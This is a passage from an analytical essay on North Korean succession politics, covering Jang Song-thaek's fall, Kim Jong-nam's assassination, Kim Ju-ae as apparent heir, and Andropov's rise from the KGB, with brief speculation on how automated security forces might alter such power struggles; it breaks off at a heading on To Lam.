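No known document sets out the arrangement, so outsiders have had to reconstruct it. Gause did so from North Korean media and interviews with defectors and South Korean specialists. In his account, each senior figure had something the heir lacked, and each had someone else in a position to watch them.

Ri could move troops, but the army's political bureau monitored his officers. Jang had influence over the police and knew how to run the economy day to day. General O Kuk-ryol, an old family loyalist, controlled a trading business that competed with Jang's. Kim Kyong-hui had no troops and settled disputes within the family. A guardian who wanted to replace the heir would have needed help from at least one of the others, who could gain more by reporting the plot than by joining it.

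By 2013 the system had changed, and Gause describes three regents around Kim Jong Un:

1. Kim Kyong-hui was the senior one. She was responsible for her nephew's political education and could veto any decision except his.
2. Jang ran daily business. He saw reports on their way up to Kim, and could comment on them and rank them by importance, but could not alter them.
3. Choe Ryong-hae, a party official without a military career, headed the army's political bureau. His reports went to Kim directly, bypassing Jang.

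Kim also met officials on Tuesdays to discuss domestic affairs and on Fridays to discuss security, and Jang attended neither meeting. This gave Kim information that had not passed through Jang. ICAS's *Current Political Dynamics Inside North Korea*, a talk Gause gave in 2014, adds that Kim could play Choe and Jang off against each other to increase his own influence.

Kim Jong Il had always ruled by making institutions compete, so the overlapping duties do not prove that he designed a regency. He may have passed on his usual way of governing to his son, under which institutions checked one another whether or not he intended them to.

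### Ri Yong-ho's removal

Kim Jong Un became supreme commander within two weeks of his father's death. In April 2012 he took over the party, its military commission and the National Defense Commission. Ri received no promotion that month, and Choe overtook him in the rankings. This placed the officials who check soldiers' loyalty above the officers who command them.

On July 15, 2012, the Politburo relieved Ri of all his posts, citing illness. A group of defectors said instead that Jang had presented a plan to transfer some of the army's businesses to the Cabinet, that Ri had attacked it as a way to divert money from the military, and that Kim had stripped Ri of his rank on the spot. The defectors were not present, but the conflict they described is plausible, since Kim was moving trading rights away from the army and Reuters later reported that many people credited Jang with Ri's fall.

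Kim then prevented anyone from inheriting Ri's position in the army. Ri's successor, Hyon Yong-chol, was an obscure corps commander whom Kim promoted to vice marshal in July and demoted in October. Four men served as armed forces minister between early 2012 and May 2013. According to South Korean sources, Kim had demoted or removed 31 senior officers since coming to power.

### The arrest and the tribunal

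In 2012 no official accompanied Kim on inspection visits more often than Jang. In 2013 state media reported that Jang joined 56 such visits and Choe about 150. Kim sent Jang to China as his envoy in August 2012 but sent Choe in May 2013.

In late November 2013 the regime executed Jang's two main deputies, Ri Ryong-ha and Jang Su-gil. On December 8 an enlarged meeting of the Politburo expelled Jang from the party, and television showed photographs of uniformed men pulling him from his seat. Four days later a special military tribunal of the Ministry of State Security, the secret police, sentenced him to death, and the ministry executed him immediately.

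Part of this was probably staged. South Korea's intelligence chief told lawmakers that his agents had reported Jang's detention by mid-November, more than three weeks before the meeting at which guards appeared to arrest him. Previous rulers had removed senior people quietly, and Gause finds only two earlier trials of senior leaders that state media reported, both in the 1950s. The publicity was evidently aimed at the North Korean elite, because it damaged Kim abroad. Stanford FSI's *Elimination of Jang Song-taek contradicts usual narrative in North Korea* argues that publishing such an explanation for the execution would do more lasting harm than the execution alone.

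### What the tribunal alleged

NK Econ Watch's *Archive for December, 2013* (2013), a page from a blog on the North Korean economy, reproduces the English text of the verdict against Jang. Most of the verdict concerns commerce and patronage, and only a few paragraphs near the end deal with the alleged coup plot.

The commercial charges are the most specific. Jang was accused of letting his subordinates sell coal and other minerals "at random", which left them in debt after brokers cheated them. In May 2013 he allegedly sold land in the Rason economic zone to a foreign country for a fifty-year term to pay those debts. He was also accused of using bank funds to buy precious metals through a secret organization, and of spending at least 4.6 million euros in 2009, some of it in a casino abroad.

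In its charges about patronage, the tribunal described a rival chain of command. It said Jang had filled his department with officials whom Kim Jong Il had punished, and had turned it into a "little kingdom" that took over Cabinet decisions, including who could set up a trading company. His followers allegedly called him "No. 1 comrade" and had disobeyed an order from the supreme commander. The tribunal also accused him of offenses against protocol, including standing up reluctantly and clapping without enthusiasm when the party conference elected Kim Jong Un to the military commission in 2010. It said he had later told a police unit to put a stone carved with Kim's letter to the unit in a shaded corner.

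The account of the coup rests on Jang's own confession. He had supposedly intended to use army officers he knew, his two deputies and the head of the police. According to the confession, he had set no date and would wait until the economy collapsed, become premier, spend his hidden funds on improving living standards and win the support of soldiers and civilians. Foreign governments would then recognize him as a reformer.

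### What to believe

The confession is nearly worthless as evidence. Jang made it in the custody of the secret police, who also supplied the judges, and he was executed the same day. Both deputies he named were already dead. The plan is also odd for a coup, since its first step was to wait for the state to fail.

What happened to the people around Jang is better evidence against the alleged plot. Choe Pu-il, the minister in charge of the police in 2013, fits the tribunal's description of a man Jang planned to use, but Gause found him still in place after the execution. The tribunal may have meant an earlier minister, or Choe may have known nothing, but a ruler who believed that his police chief featured in a plot would hardly have left him in command. Several other associates kept their jobs, and Ri Su-yong, whom newspapers had reported dead, became foreign minister in April 2014.

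Some of the charges look like old offenses or other people's failures. The casino spending dated from 2009, when Kim Jong Il was alive and could have punished it. In January 2014 North Korea's ambassador in London told Sky News that the party had forgiven Jang several times before. The tribunal also blamed him for the chaos that followed the 2009 currency reform and for poor construction in Pyongyang, which cleared everyone else. It contradicted itself about the succession, accusing Jang of obstructing the choice of Kim Jong Un while noting that Kim had promoted him and trusted him more than Kim's predecessors had.

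The claims about coal and disobedience are more credible, because South Korean intelligence described the same disputes. But the sources may not be fully independent, since Seoul's agents could have been hearing what the regime told its own officials. State media also made the claims harder to check. *North Korea is deleting history* (Jones, 2013) reports that the state news agency removed tens of thousands of older articles from its website within days, although a copy of the archive in Japan survived.

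### Whether Jang was a regent

Jang never held the title of regent, though foreign newspapers called him one and HRNK, a Washington human rights group, described Gause's later book as an account of Kim dismantling a "regent system". He never joined the Politburo's Presidium, and even in Gause's account he could not change a report or overrule his nephew.

Kim Sung Chull's *Jang Song-Thaek's Fall in North Korea* (2014), a brief for the East Asian Institute in Singapore, instead describes Jang as the head of one of the groups competing for economic interests, while Kim Jong Un tries to balance them from above. Such a faction leader uses the heir's inexperience to expand and has no particular duty to protect him.

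The disagreement over whether Jang was a regent depends partly on what the word means. The evidence is against his having exercised the ruler's authority, but he fits a looser definition, at least in 2011 and 2012, as a senior figure whom others expected to guide and protect an inexperienced heir. He could also have been both a guardian and a faction leader, a combination that makes guardians dangerous. The posts that allowed him to help his nephew also allowed him to collect money and followers.

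### Why Jang fell

The most detailed explanation for Jang's execution is rivalry over revenue. Jang had gathered export businesses that once belonged to the army. South Korean and American officials told the New York Times that Kim ordered him in autumn 2013 to return some fishing grounds on the west coast. They said that when about 150 soldiers arrived to take over the grounds, Jang's men refused to leave without his approval and drove the soldiers off in a gunfight, and Kim sent a larger force. Radio Free Asia reported two soldiers dead. In a less dramatic version, a supply office under Jang's control ignored Kim's order to provide the army with fuel and clothing.

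After Jang's execution, the army reportedly got back nearly thirty trading companies, and O Kuk-ryol regained businesses he had lost to Jang in 2010. The people who gained therefore had commercial grievances against him. But Gause points out that a dispute over the clam and coal trade explains neither the timing nor the length of the list of crimes Jang was accused of.

A real plot would explain the severity, but the confession is the only direct evidence of it. Kim's response does not look like that of a ruler who had just uncovered a military conspiracy, because he purged few people at the top, and most of the prominent generals in December 2013 were men he had recently promoted. The purge was much wider lower down. Defectors spoke of about a thousand deaths among Jang's relatives and associates, though nobody has been able to confirm this figure.

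Others see routine consolidation, in which a new ruler removes whoever is strong enough to limit him. Kim Jong Il set a family precedent in the 1970s when he pushed aside his own uncle, Kim Yong-ju, though he let him live and later return to office. Some defectors claim that Kim Jong Il's will had already called for Jang's removal. Consolidation explains why Kim would remove Jang at some point, and Goldring and Ward's findings about heirs who turn on their fathers' advisers support this explanation. It does not explain why Kim killed Jang instead of banishing him a third time, though the reason may be that Jang had come back from banishment twice.

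A fringe theory among defectors holds that the Organization and Guidance Department, the party office that vets appointments, destroyed Jang and now controls Kim as a figurehead. Gause doubts that an office devoted to personnel could run foreign and economic policy. The theory has also become less plausible as Kim has repeatedly reshuffled the party's leadership.

Kim most likely had Jang executed both because of a dispute over revenue and to consolidate power. The dispute made Jang enemies and provided a reason to investigate him, but he probably became intolerable because armed men had waited for his approval before obeying Kim, the supreme commander. Analysts disagreed about whether the killing showed strength. Lee Yun-keol, a researcher in Seoul whom VOA (2013) interviewed, thought it meant that Kim had not yet stabilized his grip. That may have been true at the time, but Kim is still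 in power thirteen years later.

### Why guardians are exposed

A guardian creates the crown-prince problem in reverse, because anyone strong enough to protect the heir is also strong enough to replace him. Neither can convincingly promise not to turn on the other. In the first months the heir needs the guardian too much to act against him, because officers know the guardian and do not know the heir, but each promotion the heir makes reduces that need.

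Whoever controls the secret police can safely move first. A guardian planning a coup has to recruit people, any of whom may inform on him. The heir needs only one agency that can listen to the guardian's conversations, question his deputies and hold them in secret. Jang had a following in the ordinary police, and according to one report their ministry acted as his private bodyguard. But the police could not protect his deputies from the Ministry of State Security, and once the deputies were dead, Jang had nobody to pass on his orders. When he learned of the investigation, he reportedly asked to see Kim, but somebody blocked the meeting.

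The mutual checks among the guardians also came to help the heir. Jang probably helped to remove Ri, the one man who could have moved troops. Choe Ryong-hae and Kim Won-hong, the head of the secret police, then had their own reasons to help the heir against Jang, who had purged several of Kim Won-hong's senior officials. If the story about U's files is true, Jang had helped Kim Won-hong get the post he later used to pursue Jang. The guardians could have protected themselves by refusing to act against one another, but each stood to gain from a colleague's fall.

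Automated security forces would change this bargain, though any account of how is a projection. If machines had obeyed Kim Jong Un personally from the day his father died, he would not have needed his uncle to win over the officers. But someone would still have had to add him to the system's list of recognized commanders. Whoever held that update authority would have been the most important guardian, and so the one Kim had most reason to fear. Divided command would have been another danger. Machines that took orders only from Jang's department would have turned the soldiers away from the fishing grounds just as his men did.

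Kim Jong-un also dismissed his secret police chief, Kim Won-hong, in January 2017, after the party had investigated his ministry. Kim Jong-un's aunt, Kim Kyong-hui, reappeared beside him at a concert in January 2020, after press reports had variously placed her in a coma and in a European clinic. Choe Ryong-hae became the formal head of state in 2019, although many specialists had regarded him as an opportunist with little power of his own.

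## Kim Jong-nam's assassination and the preparation of Kim Ju-ae

Relatives born into the Kim family are a more lasting problem for a North Korean ruler than those who, like Jang Song-thaek, married into it. China's party ended Sun Zhengcai's prospects by dismissing and jailing him, but dismissing a grandson of North Korea's founder, Kim Il Sung, would not remove the family tie. Since 2013 North Korea's Ten Principles, a code that citizens have to study, have required the party to carry on the "Paektu bloodline", meaning Kim Il Sung's family. The name refers to the mountain where, in the official history, he fought the Japanese.

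The doctrine helps the elite agree on a ruler because it excludes every general and party secretary outside the family, but it leaves several family members with some claim. The regime calls half-brothers and their children "side branches" to set them apart from the main line. The ruler decides who belongs to which, but plotters or a foreign government could disagree. Exiling a relative doesn't solve this, because he is harder to watch abroad and another state may protect him as a possible replacement.

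### How Kim Jong-nam lost his place

Kim Jong-nam, born in 1971, was Kim Jong Il's eldest son, and from about 1994 to 2001 outsiders generally expected him to succeed his father. His mother, the actress Song Hye-rim, had left her husband for Kim Jong Il, who hid the relationship and the boy from his father, Kim Il Sung. Jong-nam grew up in a secluded villa near Pyongyang and later studied in Switzerland and the Soviet Union.

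In May 2001 Japanese immigration officers caught Kim Jong-nam at Narita airport with a forged Dominican passport. He told them he wanted to visit Tokyo Disneyland, and Japan deported him to China. The incident probably finished a candidacy that was already weak, although it is usually given as the reason he lost the succession. In e-mails that the Japanese journalist Yoji Gomi published in 2012, he wrote that his father had grown wary of him because he came home from Europe in favor of economic reform. He also had rivals in the two sons of Kim Jong Il's newer partner, Ko Yong-hui, one of whom was Kim Jong Un.

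From about 2003 Kim Jong-nam lived abroad, mostly in Macau and Beijing. In October 2010, just after the party conference that introduced Kim Jong Un, he told the Japanese broadcaster TV Asahi that he personally opposed a third generation of hereditary rule, though he would help his brother from abroad if asked. He went further in e-mails, predicting that his brother would be a figurehead for the existing elite and that the regime would not last long.

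Kim Jong-nam never said publicly that he wanted to rule, but a claimant can be dangerous without ambition, since other people can act in his name. In 2018 the Japanese broadcaster NHK reported that Jang Song-thaek had told China's leader, Hu Jintao, in 2012 that he wanted Kim Jong-nam to take over, and that a Chinese official had passed this on to Pyongyang. Nobody has confirmed the story. South Korea's intelligence chief told lawmakers after the assassination that North Korean agents had already tried to kill Kim Jong-nam in 2012, and that he had afterward written to his brother begging for his life.

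### The killing at Kuala Lumpur airport

At about 9 a.m. on February 13, 2017, Kim Jong-nam was waiting in Kuala Lumpur for a flight to Macau, carrying a passport in the name of Kim Chol, when two women smeared a liquid on his face. He asked airport staff for help, walked to the clinic and died on the way to hospital. Eleven days later, Malaysian police announced that swabs from his face and eyes contained VX, a nerve agent that can kill with a drop on the skin.

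Kim Jong-nam was carrying an antidote to VX and $124,000 in cash when he was attacked, according to *Trump Administration Says North Korea Used VX* (Miller, 2018). The antidote suggests that he expected to be poisoned. There is no agreed explanation for the cash. A police officer testified that Kim had met a Korean-American man on the island of Langkawi a few days earlier, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Kim had been a CIA source. If so, his contacts may have mattered more to Pyongyang than his opinions, most of which were years old by then.

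The women were Siti Aisyah, an Indonesian, and Doan Thi Huong, a Vietnamese. They said that men they believed were television producers had paid them to play pranks on strangers, and that they thought this was another prank. Prosecutors answered that both had hurried to washrooms with their hands away from their bodies.

Four North Korean men left Malaysia on the day of the assassination and reached Pyongyang by way of Jakarta, Dubai and Vladivostok. Police arrested a fifth North Korean but deported him for lack of evidence. Three more people they wanted to question, including a diplomat, sheltered in the North Korean embassy. North Korea insisted that the dead man was an ordinary citizen who had suffered a heart attack, and it barred Malaysians in Pyongyang from leaving the country. At the end of March, Malaysia sent the body to North Korea and let the three leave the embassy in exchange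 for the return of nine Malaysians.

Only the two women stood trial. In August 2018 the judge let the case continue, finding enough evidence that they had conspired with the four missing men. He could not rule out a political assassination but saw no concrete proof of one. In March 2019, after Indonesian lobbying, prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Siti Aisyah without explanation. Huong pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of causing injury by dangerous means and was released that May.

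Malaysia identified the poison and named suspects, but no court decided who gave the order. The US State Department formally determined on February 22, 2018 that the North Korean state was responsible, and sanctions followed on March 5, according to The Leader's *US imposes sanctions over NKorea slaying*. The sanctions had little effect, since those listed by Baker McKenzie (2018) include ending arms sales and most foreign aid, which North Korea was not getting from Washington anyway. The department did not publish its intelligence. Still, the use of a military nerve agent, the presence of a diplomat among the wanted men and North Korea's willingness to hold hostages for them are hard to explain without state involvement. It is a strong inference that Kim Jong Un personally gave the order, because few officials would dare to kill his brother without asking him.

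### The relatives who remain

Kim Jong-nam's son, Kim Han-sol, was 21 when his father died. He had grown up largely in Macau and studied in Bosnia and Paris, and in a 2012 television interview he had called his uncle a dictator. Three weeks after the killing, he appeared in a video saying that his father was dead and that he was with his mother and sister. A group then called Cheollima Civil Defense had helped them escape. It later renamed itself Free Joseon and declared itself a provisional government for North Korea, but it has not presented Kim Han-sol as its leader, and he has not asked for power. He reportedly lives in the United States under CIA protection. The assassination therefore passed the eldest line's claim from a man China could watch in Macau to a younger man protected by North Korea's main enemy.

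Kim Jong Un's half-uncle Kim Pyong-il, once a possible rival to Kim Jong Il for the succession, survived decades abroad. He served as ambassador to a series of European countries from 1988 until he returned home in 2019. He told reporters nothing and depended on the state for his salary, and his own embassy staff could watch him. Kim Jong Un's elder full brother, Kim Jong-chol, holds no known post. He is best known for attending Eric Clapton concerts in London in 2015.

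Both men survived by staying quiet, and Kim Jong-nam may have died because he talked. His cousin Yi Han-yong, who had no claim to the leadership, published a book about the family in South Korea, and unknown attackers shot him there in 1997. The regime may punish disclosure and foreign contacts as much as it fears rival heirs.

### Kim Ju-ae in public

Kim Jong Un had hidden from the public until he was in his twenties, but he has done the opposite with his daughter. On November 18, 2022, she watched an intercontinental missile launch with him. State media published the photographs the next day and called her his "beloved" daughter, then his "most beloved" one within days.

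The regime's treatment of Kim Ju-ae changed quickly. At a banquet for the army's 75th anniversary in February 2023, she sat between her parents with generals standing behind them, and state media began to call her "respected". At a parade that September, Marshal Pak Jong-chon, one of the country's top soldiers, knelt on one knee to speak to her. In March 2024, state media called father and daughter "great persons of guidance", a term usually reserved for a leader or a successor.

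Kim Ju-ae's first known trip abroad was in September 2025, when she stepped off the train behind her father in Beijing, though she did not join him at the military parade there. On January 1, 2026, she visited the mausoleum of Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il with her parents. During 2026 state media have shown her shooting and driving a new tank. In September she attended the commissioning of a destroyer. The New Indian Express' *North Korean defectors view Kim Jong Un's daughter as his possible successor* (2026) places her at a drone exhibition on October 29.

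Tae Yongho, a senior diplomat who defected in 2016, thinks officials are following the protocol they once used for Kim Jong Un. But Kim Jong Un became a general and a vice chairman of the party's military commission before the public saw his face, while his daughter holds neither position after four years of publicity. According to WNYC's *'Like gods reigning over humans'* (2026), all of her dozens of appearances have been at her father's side, so there is no sign yet that anybody takes orders from her.

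### What South Korean intelligence has concluded

South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) has moved toward treating her as the heir in small steps.

| Date | What the NIS told lawmakers or the press |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Her appearances signal another hereditary succession, but she is not necessarily the successor |
| January 2024 | She is the most likely successor for now |
| July 2024 | She is in training, and Kim could still change his mind |
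| September 2025 | The Beijing trip strengthened her position as successor |
| February 2026 | She has moved from training to the stage of designation |
| April 2026 | It is fair to regard her as the successor |
| September 1, 2026 | She is "in effect" at the stage of designation |
| September 10, 2026 | She may have an older brother, but he could not be the heir |
| October 29, 2026 | Her status as designated successor is becoming firmer |

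The later entries add less than they seem to. The agency had already spoken of designation in February, and its director's wording in April was stronger than the agency's in September. Most of these statements reach the public through lawmakers who summarize closed briefings, so small differences in phrasing may come from the lawmakers.

The agency's evidence comes partly from interpreting photographs. On October 29, according to *N. Korea builds ‘military leader' narrative around Kim Ju-ae* (Jung, 2026), the agency saw Kim Ju-ae's appearances at nuclear and missile events as a sign that Pyongyang was presenting her as a future military leader. At the same session, according to *김주애 이름 첫 공식확인…"APEC 전후, 북·미 대화 국면전환* (NewsTomato, 2026), it judged talks between Kim Jong-un and Washington more likely, largely because his foreign minister had been so prominent on a trip to China. The April statement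 matters most because the director, Lee Jong-seok, said it rested on credible intelligence and not just on circumstances, according to *국정원 "언론 노출 많은 北 김주애, 사실상 후계자 내정 단계* (이 and 조, 2026). He did not describe that intelligence, and outsiders cannot check it.

The record of South Korea's National Intelligence Service gives reasons for caution. The agency learned of Kim Jong Il's death in 2011 from North Korean television. In February 2016, South Korean officials told reporters that Pyongyang had executed Ri Yong-gil, the chief of the General Staff, but he reappeared three months later with new posts. The agency did know of Jang Song-thaek's fall before state media announced it. Its mistakes have mostly concerned events behind closed doors, and an heir's preparation is partly public.

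### Reasons for doubt

The agency is least sure about the rest of the family. In 2023 a lawmaker said it had reported that Kim Ju-ae had an older brother, but the agency then said it was still checking. It was still doing so in September 2026, according to ABC News' *S. Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong Un has a son* (2026). It also believes there is a younger child but does not know the child's sex. It said an older brother could not inherit but did not publicly explain why. Nobody outside the leadership had seen an adult photograph of Kim Jong Un before September 2010, so a son's absence from state television is weak evidence that he has none.

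Her sex is another reason to doubt that she will succeed her father. All three of North Korea's rulers have been men, and some experts doubt that elderly officials would accept a woman's command. They add that if she married and passed power to her child, it would leave the Kim family's male line. The Associated Press interviewed 11 defectors, and eight thought she was the heir. The other three pointed to the country's patriarchal culture as a reason for doubt. Most of the eight have only state television to go on, although some said that contacts inside the country agreed with them. Lee Si-young, who runs a radio station for North Koreans, thought that gender hardly matters because people regard the Kims almost as gods. That may be true of the public, but generals and party secretaries will have more influence over a succession.

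Some experts also think Kim, at 42, is too young to name an heir because doing so would weaken him. By Tullock's reasoning, though, Kim Ju-ae is a safe heir because she is about 29 years younger than her father. At 13, she also has no troops or clients and cannot plausibly seize power for years. Kim can show the elite that the family will continue while avoiding the creation of a rival, and he can still easily change his mind. Her lack of a title is consistent with this, since a title would give officials a reason to report to her.

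Kim Ju-ae is probably Kim Jong-un's intended heir. The main uncertainty is whether he will still want her to succeed him in ten or fifteen years, when the choice begins to have drawbacks for him. By then a younger sibling would also be an adult.

### If Kim Jong Un died while she was a child

The benefit of such a young heir depends on Kim living long enough. The NIS considers him extremely obese and at high risk of cardiovascular disease, though it sees no other signs of poor health. His father had his first stroke at 66 and died three years later.

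If Kim Jong-un died now, Kim Ju-ae would be too young to hold any important office. The party admits members from the age of 18, which she will reach in about 2031, and North Koreans can stand for parliament from 17. The leadership could waive its own rules, but it would still need an adult to give orders.

One provision that might help is the post of first secretary, a deputy to the general secretary, which the party created when it revised its rules in January 2021. (Kim himself used that title for the top post from 2012 to 2016.) A plenum of the Central Committee elects the first secretary. Nobody is publicly known to have held the post, and the party does not routinely publish its rules, so the provision may have changed since. The 2021 rules also leave open whether a deputy would keep any authority after the general secretary died. Members of the Politburo's Presidium may chair its meetings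 if the general secretary delegates the task, which a dead leader cannot do. The 2022 law on nuclear forces covers an attack on the leadership, not a natural death.

The obvious regent is Kim Yo-jong, Kim Jong Un's younger sister, who is in her late thirties. She has spoken for him in dealings with Seoul and Washington, and she is the only woman among the party's 17 department directors. Unlike Jang, she belongs to the bloodline. In August 2020 the NIS called her in effect the second most powerful person in the country. Five months later she lost her alternate seat on the Politburo, so her influence depends on her brother's favor, and she is not known to have ever commanded soldiers or police.

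Kim Ju-ae would need the support of someone with authority over the military. One candidate is Pak Jong-chon, the marshal who knelt to speak to her at a parade in 2023. The Korea Times' *N. Korea names new defense minister amid modernization drive* (2026) reports that he became a vice chairman of the party's military commission in August. Ri Yong-ho received the same post in 2010.

A regent from the bloodline could also take power for herself, and Korea has a precedent. King Danjong came to the throne in 1452 as a boy, and his dying father had asked senior ministers to protect him. His uncle, Prince Suyang, killed the leading ministers the next year and took the throne in 1455. Danjong died two years later, probably on his uncle's orders.

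Jang's career is a poor guide to how such a regency would go, because Kim Jong Un was an adult in 2011 and could promote officers and dismiss guardians himself, which a 13-year-old could not do. Kim Ju-ae would turn 27, the age at which her father took power, in about 2040, and for most of the time until then the guardians would have more to fear from one another than from her. At first, a small group would most likely rule in her name, with Kim Yo-jong as its public face. Whether this arrangement would last is much harder to predict. The regime has gone through two hereditary successions without any known public resistance, but in both the heir was a grown man.

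North Korea has no automated forces, so this is a projection, but such forces would change the value of these relatives. A claimant abroad is dangerous mainly because officers might rally to him. Machines that accepted orders only from listed commanders would ignore Kim Han-sol, so a ruler might have less reason to hunt him. Inside the country, Kim Ju-ae would become more valuable. If Kim Jong-un had listed her as the next commander, the forces would obey orders issued with her credentials from the day he died, and whichever adult had charge of her could issue them.

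## Security chiefs who became party leader

In the Soviet Union and Vietnam, a former head of the police became party leader. Yuri Andropov chaired the KGB, the Soviet secret police and intelligence service, from 1967 until 1982, and became general secretary two days after Leonid Brezhnev died. To Lam was Vietnam's minister of public security from 2016 until 2024, and became general secretary two weeks after Nguyen Phu Trong died. In North Korea, the heads of the secret police have served the ruling family or lost their posts.

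Both men won a Central Committee vote without using troops. The police held few seats there, so each man needed the support of people who did not work for him.

### How files become votes

A police chief in a single-party regime usually knows more about his colleagues than they know about one another. Many senior officials have taken gifts, found jobs for relatives or protected a friend's business, and the police can influence which of these cases lead to investigations. The party normally has to approve action against a senior member, but its leaders rely on evidence the police collected.

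Suppose that a ten-member Politburo is evenly split between two contenders. If an investigation forces out one of the first contender's supporters, the second wins by 5 votes to 4. If that supporter instead changes sides because of what is in his file, the second wins by 6 to 4, and nobody outside the Politburo needs to know why. Forcing a member out also opens a seat, which an ally may fill. Members who have not been threatened may become cautious too, since they don't know what is in their own files.

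This power can also backfire, because colleagues who expect a police chief to use his files against them once he wins have a reason to unite against him first.

Control of guards and telephones gives a security chief a brief advantage when a leader dies. The KGB protected the Soviet leaders and ran their secure telephone lines, so its officers could learn of a death early and affect who else heard about it.

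### Andropov and Brezhnev's family

Andropov was a party official before he ran the KGB. He was ambassador to Hungary when Soviet troops crushed the uprising there in 1956, and became a Central Committee secretary in 1962. In 1967 Brezhnev made him head of the KGB, replacing Vladimir Semichastny, an ally of Brezhnev's rival Alexander Shelepin. The Christian Science Monitor's *Brezhnev succession*, a May 1982 report from Moscow, describes the appointment as part of an effort to secure the party's control of the secret police. Andropov became a full member of the Politburo in 1973.

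Brezhnev also had his own people inside the KGB. One was Semyon Tsvigun, Andropov's first deputy, who had known Brezhnev since the early 1950s. By January 1982 investigators were looking into diamond smuggling among friends of Brezhnev's daughter, Galina. Tsvigun died of a gunshot wound on January 19, apparently by suicide. According to one story, Mikhail Suslov, the party's senior ideologist, had just accused him of shielding Brezhnev's family, though a later KGB chairman said Tsvigun had cancer. Suslov died six days after Tsvigun.

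Brezhnev did not sign Tsvigun's obituary. According to a 1982 report in the Reagan Library's files, a growing number of rumors and dismissals after Suslov's death seemed to be aimed at Brezhnev's circle.

Nobody has shown that Andropov directed all of this. Robert Gates, then head of analysis at the US Central Intelligence Agency, thought Andropov had at least exploited it. In the CIA's *Andropov* (1982), a memo written a week after Brezhnev's death, Gates saw the KGB's role in exposing the family as a sign that Andropov would use corruption as a political weapon.

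Insiders probably learned little new from the cases. A colleague had told the Central Committee official Anatoly Chernyaev of shocking corruption by Brezhnev's son-in-law on foreign trips, according to the National Security Archive (2022), which published Chernyaev's 1982 diary. Official inquiries damaged Brezhnev more than such gossip because they suggested that he could no longer protect his family's friends, and so might not be able to protect his chosen successor.

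### Why Andropov left the KGB

That successor was Konstantin Chernenko, a longtime aide whom Brezhnev promoted after Suslov's death. Chernenko's opponents responded by moving Andropov to the Secretariat, the party office that manages appointments and checks that officials carry out Politburo decisions. The Central Committee elected him on May 24, 1982, and he gave up the KGB within days.

Foreign analysts had seen the KGB post as a handicap, according to the Monitor, and Gates called the Secretariat a "more appropriate and acceptable launching point". Neither explains the handicap at length, but the party had reason to fear a security chief as leader. Stalin's police had killed a large part of the party's leadership, and in 1953 his heirs had arrested Lavrenty Beria partly out of fear that he would do the same. A general secretary who still ran the KGB would have commanded both the party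 and the body that could arrest its members. The Secretariat also gave Andropov a say he had lacked in the careers of the provincial party officials who filled much of the Central Committee. Khrushchev and Brezhnev had both risen to the top from the Secretariat.

Andropov took a risk by leaving the KGB. The Spectator (1982) pointed out that September that he had given up his power base, so a great deal depended on who replaced him. Brezhnev needed a loyal chairman who would cut Andropov off from his former subordinates, and he had at least two suitable candidates among the KGB's deputy chairmen. The job went instead to Vitaly Fedorchuk, the head of the KGB in Ukraine, who had ties to both Brezhnev and Andropov. That summer, the CIA's *USSR Monthly Review* (1982) considered Fedorchuk a compromise choice and doubted that he could keep Andropov away from his KGB contacts.

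Andropov could give up the KGB chairmanship and keep some of its power because KGB officers remembered him and thought they might soon be working for him again. An automated system that obeyed only the chairman would have stopped taking his orders the day Fedorchuk replaced him, much as one that obeyed only Cuba's president would not take orders from Raúl Castro, who no longer holds that office. This is a projection, but a police chief facing that loss would have a strong reason to secure authority over the system's updates before he left, or to stay in his post.

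### The vote of November 1982

Brezhnev died on Wednesday, November 10. The next day the party newspaper announced that Andropov would chair the funeral commission, and on Friday the Central Committee elected him general secretary. The vote was unanimous, according to The Press' *Andropov chosen* (1982), and Chernenko himself had proposed Andropov.

The real decision had come earlier, in the Politburo. The CIA's *USSR Monthly Review* (1983) reconstructed the sides partly from Moscow rumors:

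| Member | Main post | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dmitry Ustinov | Defense minister | Andropov |
| Andrei Gromyko | Foreign minister | Andropov |
| Volodymyr Shcherbytsky | Party leader in Ukraine | Andropov |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | Party secretary | Possibly Andropov |
| Grigory Romanov | Party leader in Leningrad | Possibly Andropov |
| Nikolai Tikhonov | Prime minister | Chernenko |
| Dinmukhamed Kunaev | Party leader in Kazakhstan | Chernenko |
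| Viktor Grishin | Party leader in Moscow | Possibly Chernenko |

Arvid Pelshe was probably too sick to take part, and Andrei Kirilenko, once the favorite to succeed Brezhnev, was ill and about to lose his seat. Including the two candidates, the count is six to four for Andropov. If Gorbachev and Romanov had backed Chernenko instead, it would have been six to four for him. The CIA did not know whether the Politburo had held a formal vote.

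Ustinov was probably the most important backer. Another CIA paper reports that he nominated Andropov in the Politburo. Ustinov had spent his career running the arms industry and had never commanded troops, so he could speak for the army without raising the fears of a military takeover that a professional general might have raised. One analyst in the 1983 review questioned whether he and Andropov were really allies, but most of the other evidence suggests they were.

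Another contributor to that review considered whether the police or the army could have forced the result and sorted the possibilities by how far each departed from normal Soviet practice.

| What might have happened | How the analyst classed it | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Force or control of communications kept some Politburo members from the meeting | Coup | None |
| Threats made the Politburo accept Andropov | Coup | None |
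| Threats made the Central Committee abandon Chernenko | Coup | None |
| Control of telephones and travel affected who attended a smaller meeting before the plenum | Short of a coup | Unconfirmed press reports |
| Ustinov told colleagues that the army trusted Andropov | Tolerable politics | Some indications |
| Andropov used damaging KGB material on individual opponents | Tolerable politics | Possible, since he had used such material to weaken Brezhnev |

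By this standard, a KGB chief could use his colleagues' files to pressure them and still win a normal succession. But Andropov's win can be explained without blackmail. Ustinov and Gromyko reportedly had little respect for Chernenko, and many officials wanted a firmer leader after Brezhnev's long decline. Meduza's *A sense of gloom* (2025), about a declassified CIA report, mentions a Soviet research institute employee who said in 1981 that Andropov was the Politburo member best suited to be a strong leader. Andropov also had a reputation for honesty, which helped him more as the Brezhnev family's troubles became known.

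Gates believed the leadership had settled on Andropov in the spring, probably with Brezhnev's agreement. The 1983 review's lead assessment instead concluded that the contest stayed open while Brezhnev lived, because Chernenko remained so active that autumn. The second view is more convincing, because if Brezhnev had agreed to Andropov in May, he would have had little reason to keep promoting Chernenko.

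Andropov won the vote but did not control the Politburo. No full member had served under him or owed him a career, so he depended on the people who had chosen him. He reportedly wanted Chernenko to take the vacant presidency, which would have removed Chernenko from the Secretariat, but the Politburo left the post empty until Andropov took it in June 1983. He was gravely ill by then and died in February 1984. The Politburo then chose Chernenko, who had never run the police.

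### To Lam and the anti-corruption campaign

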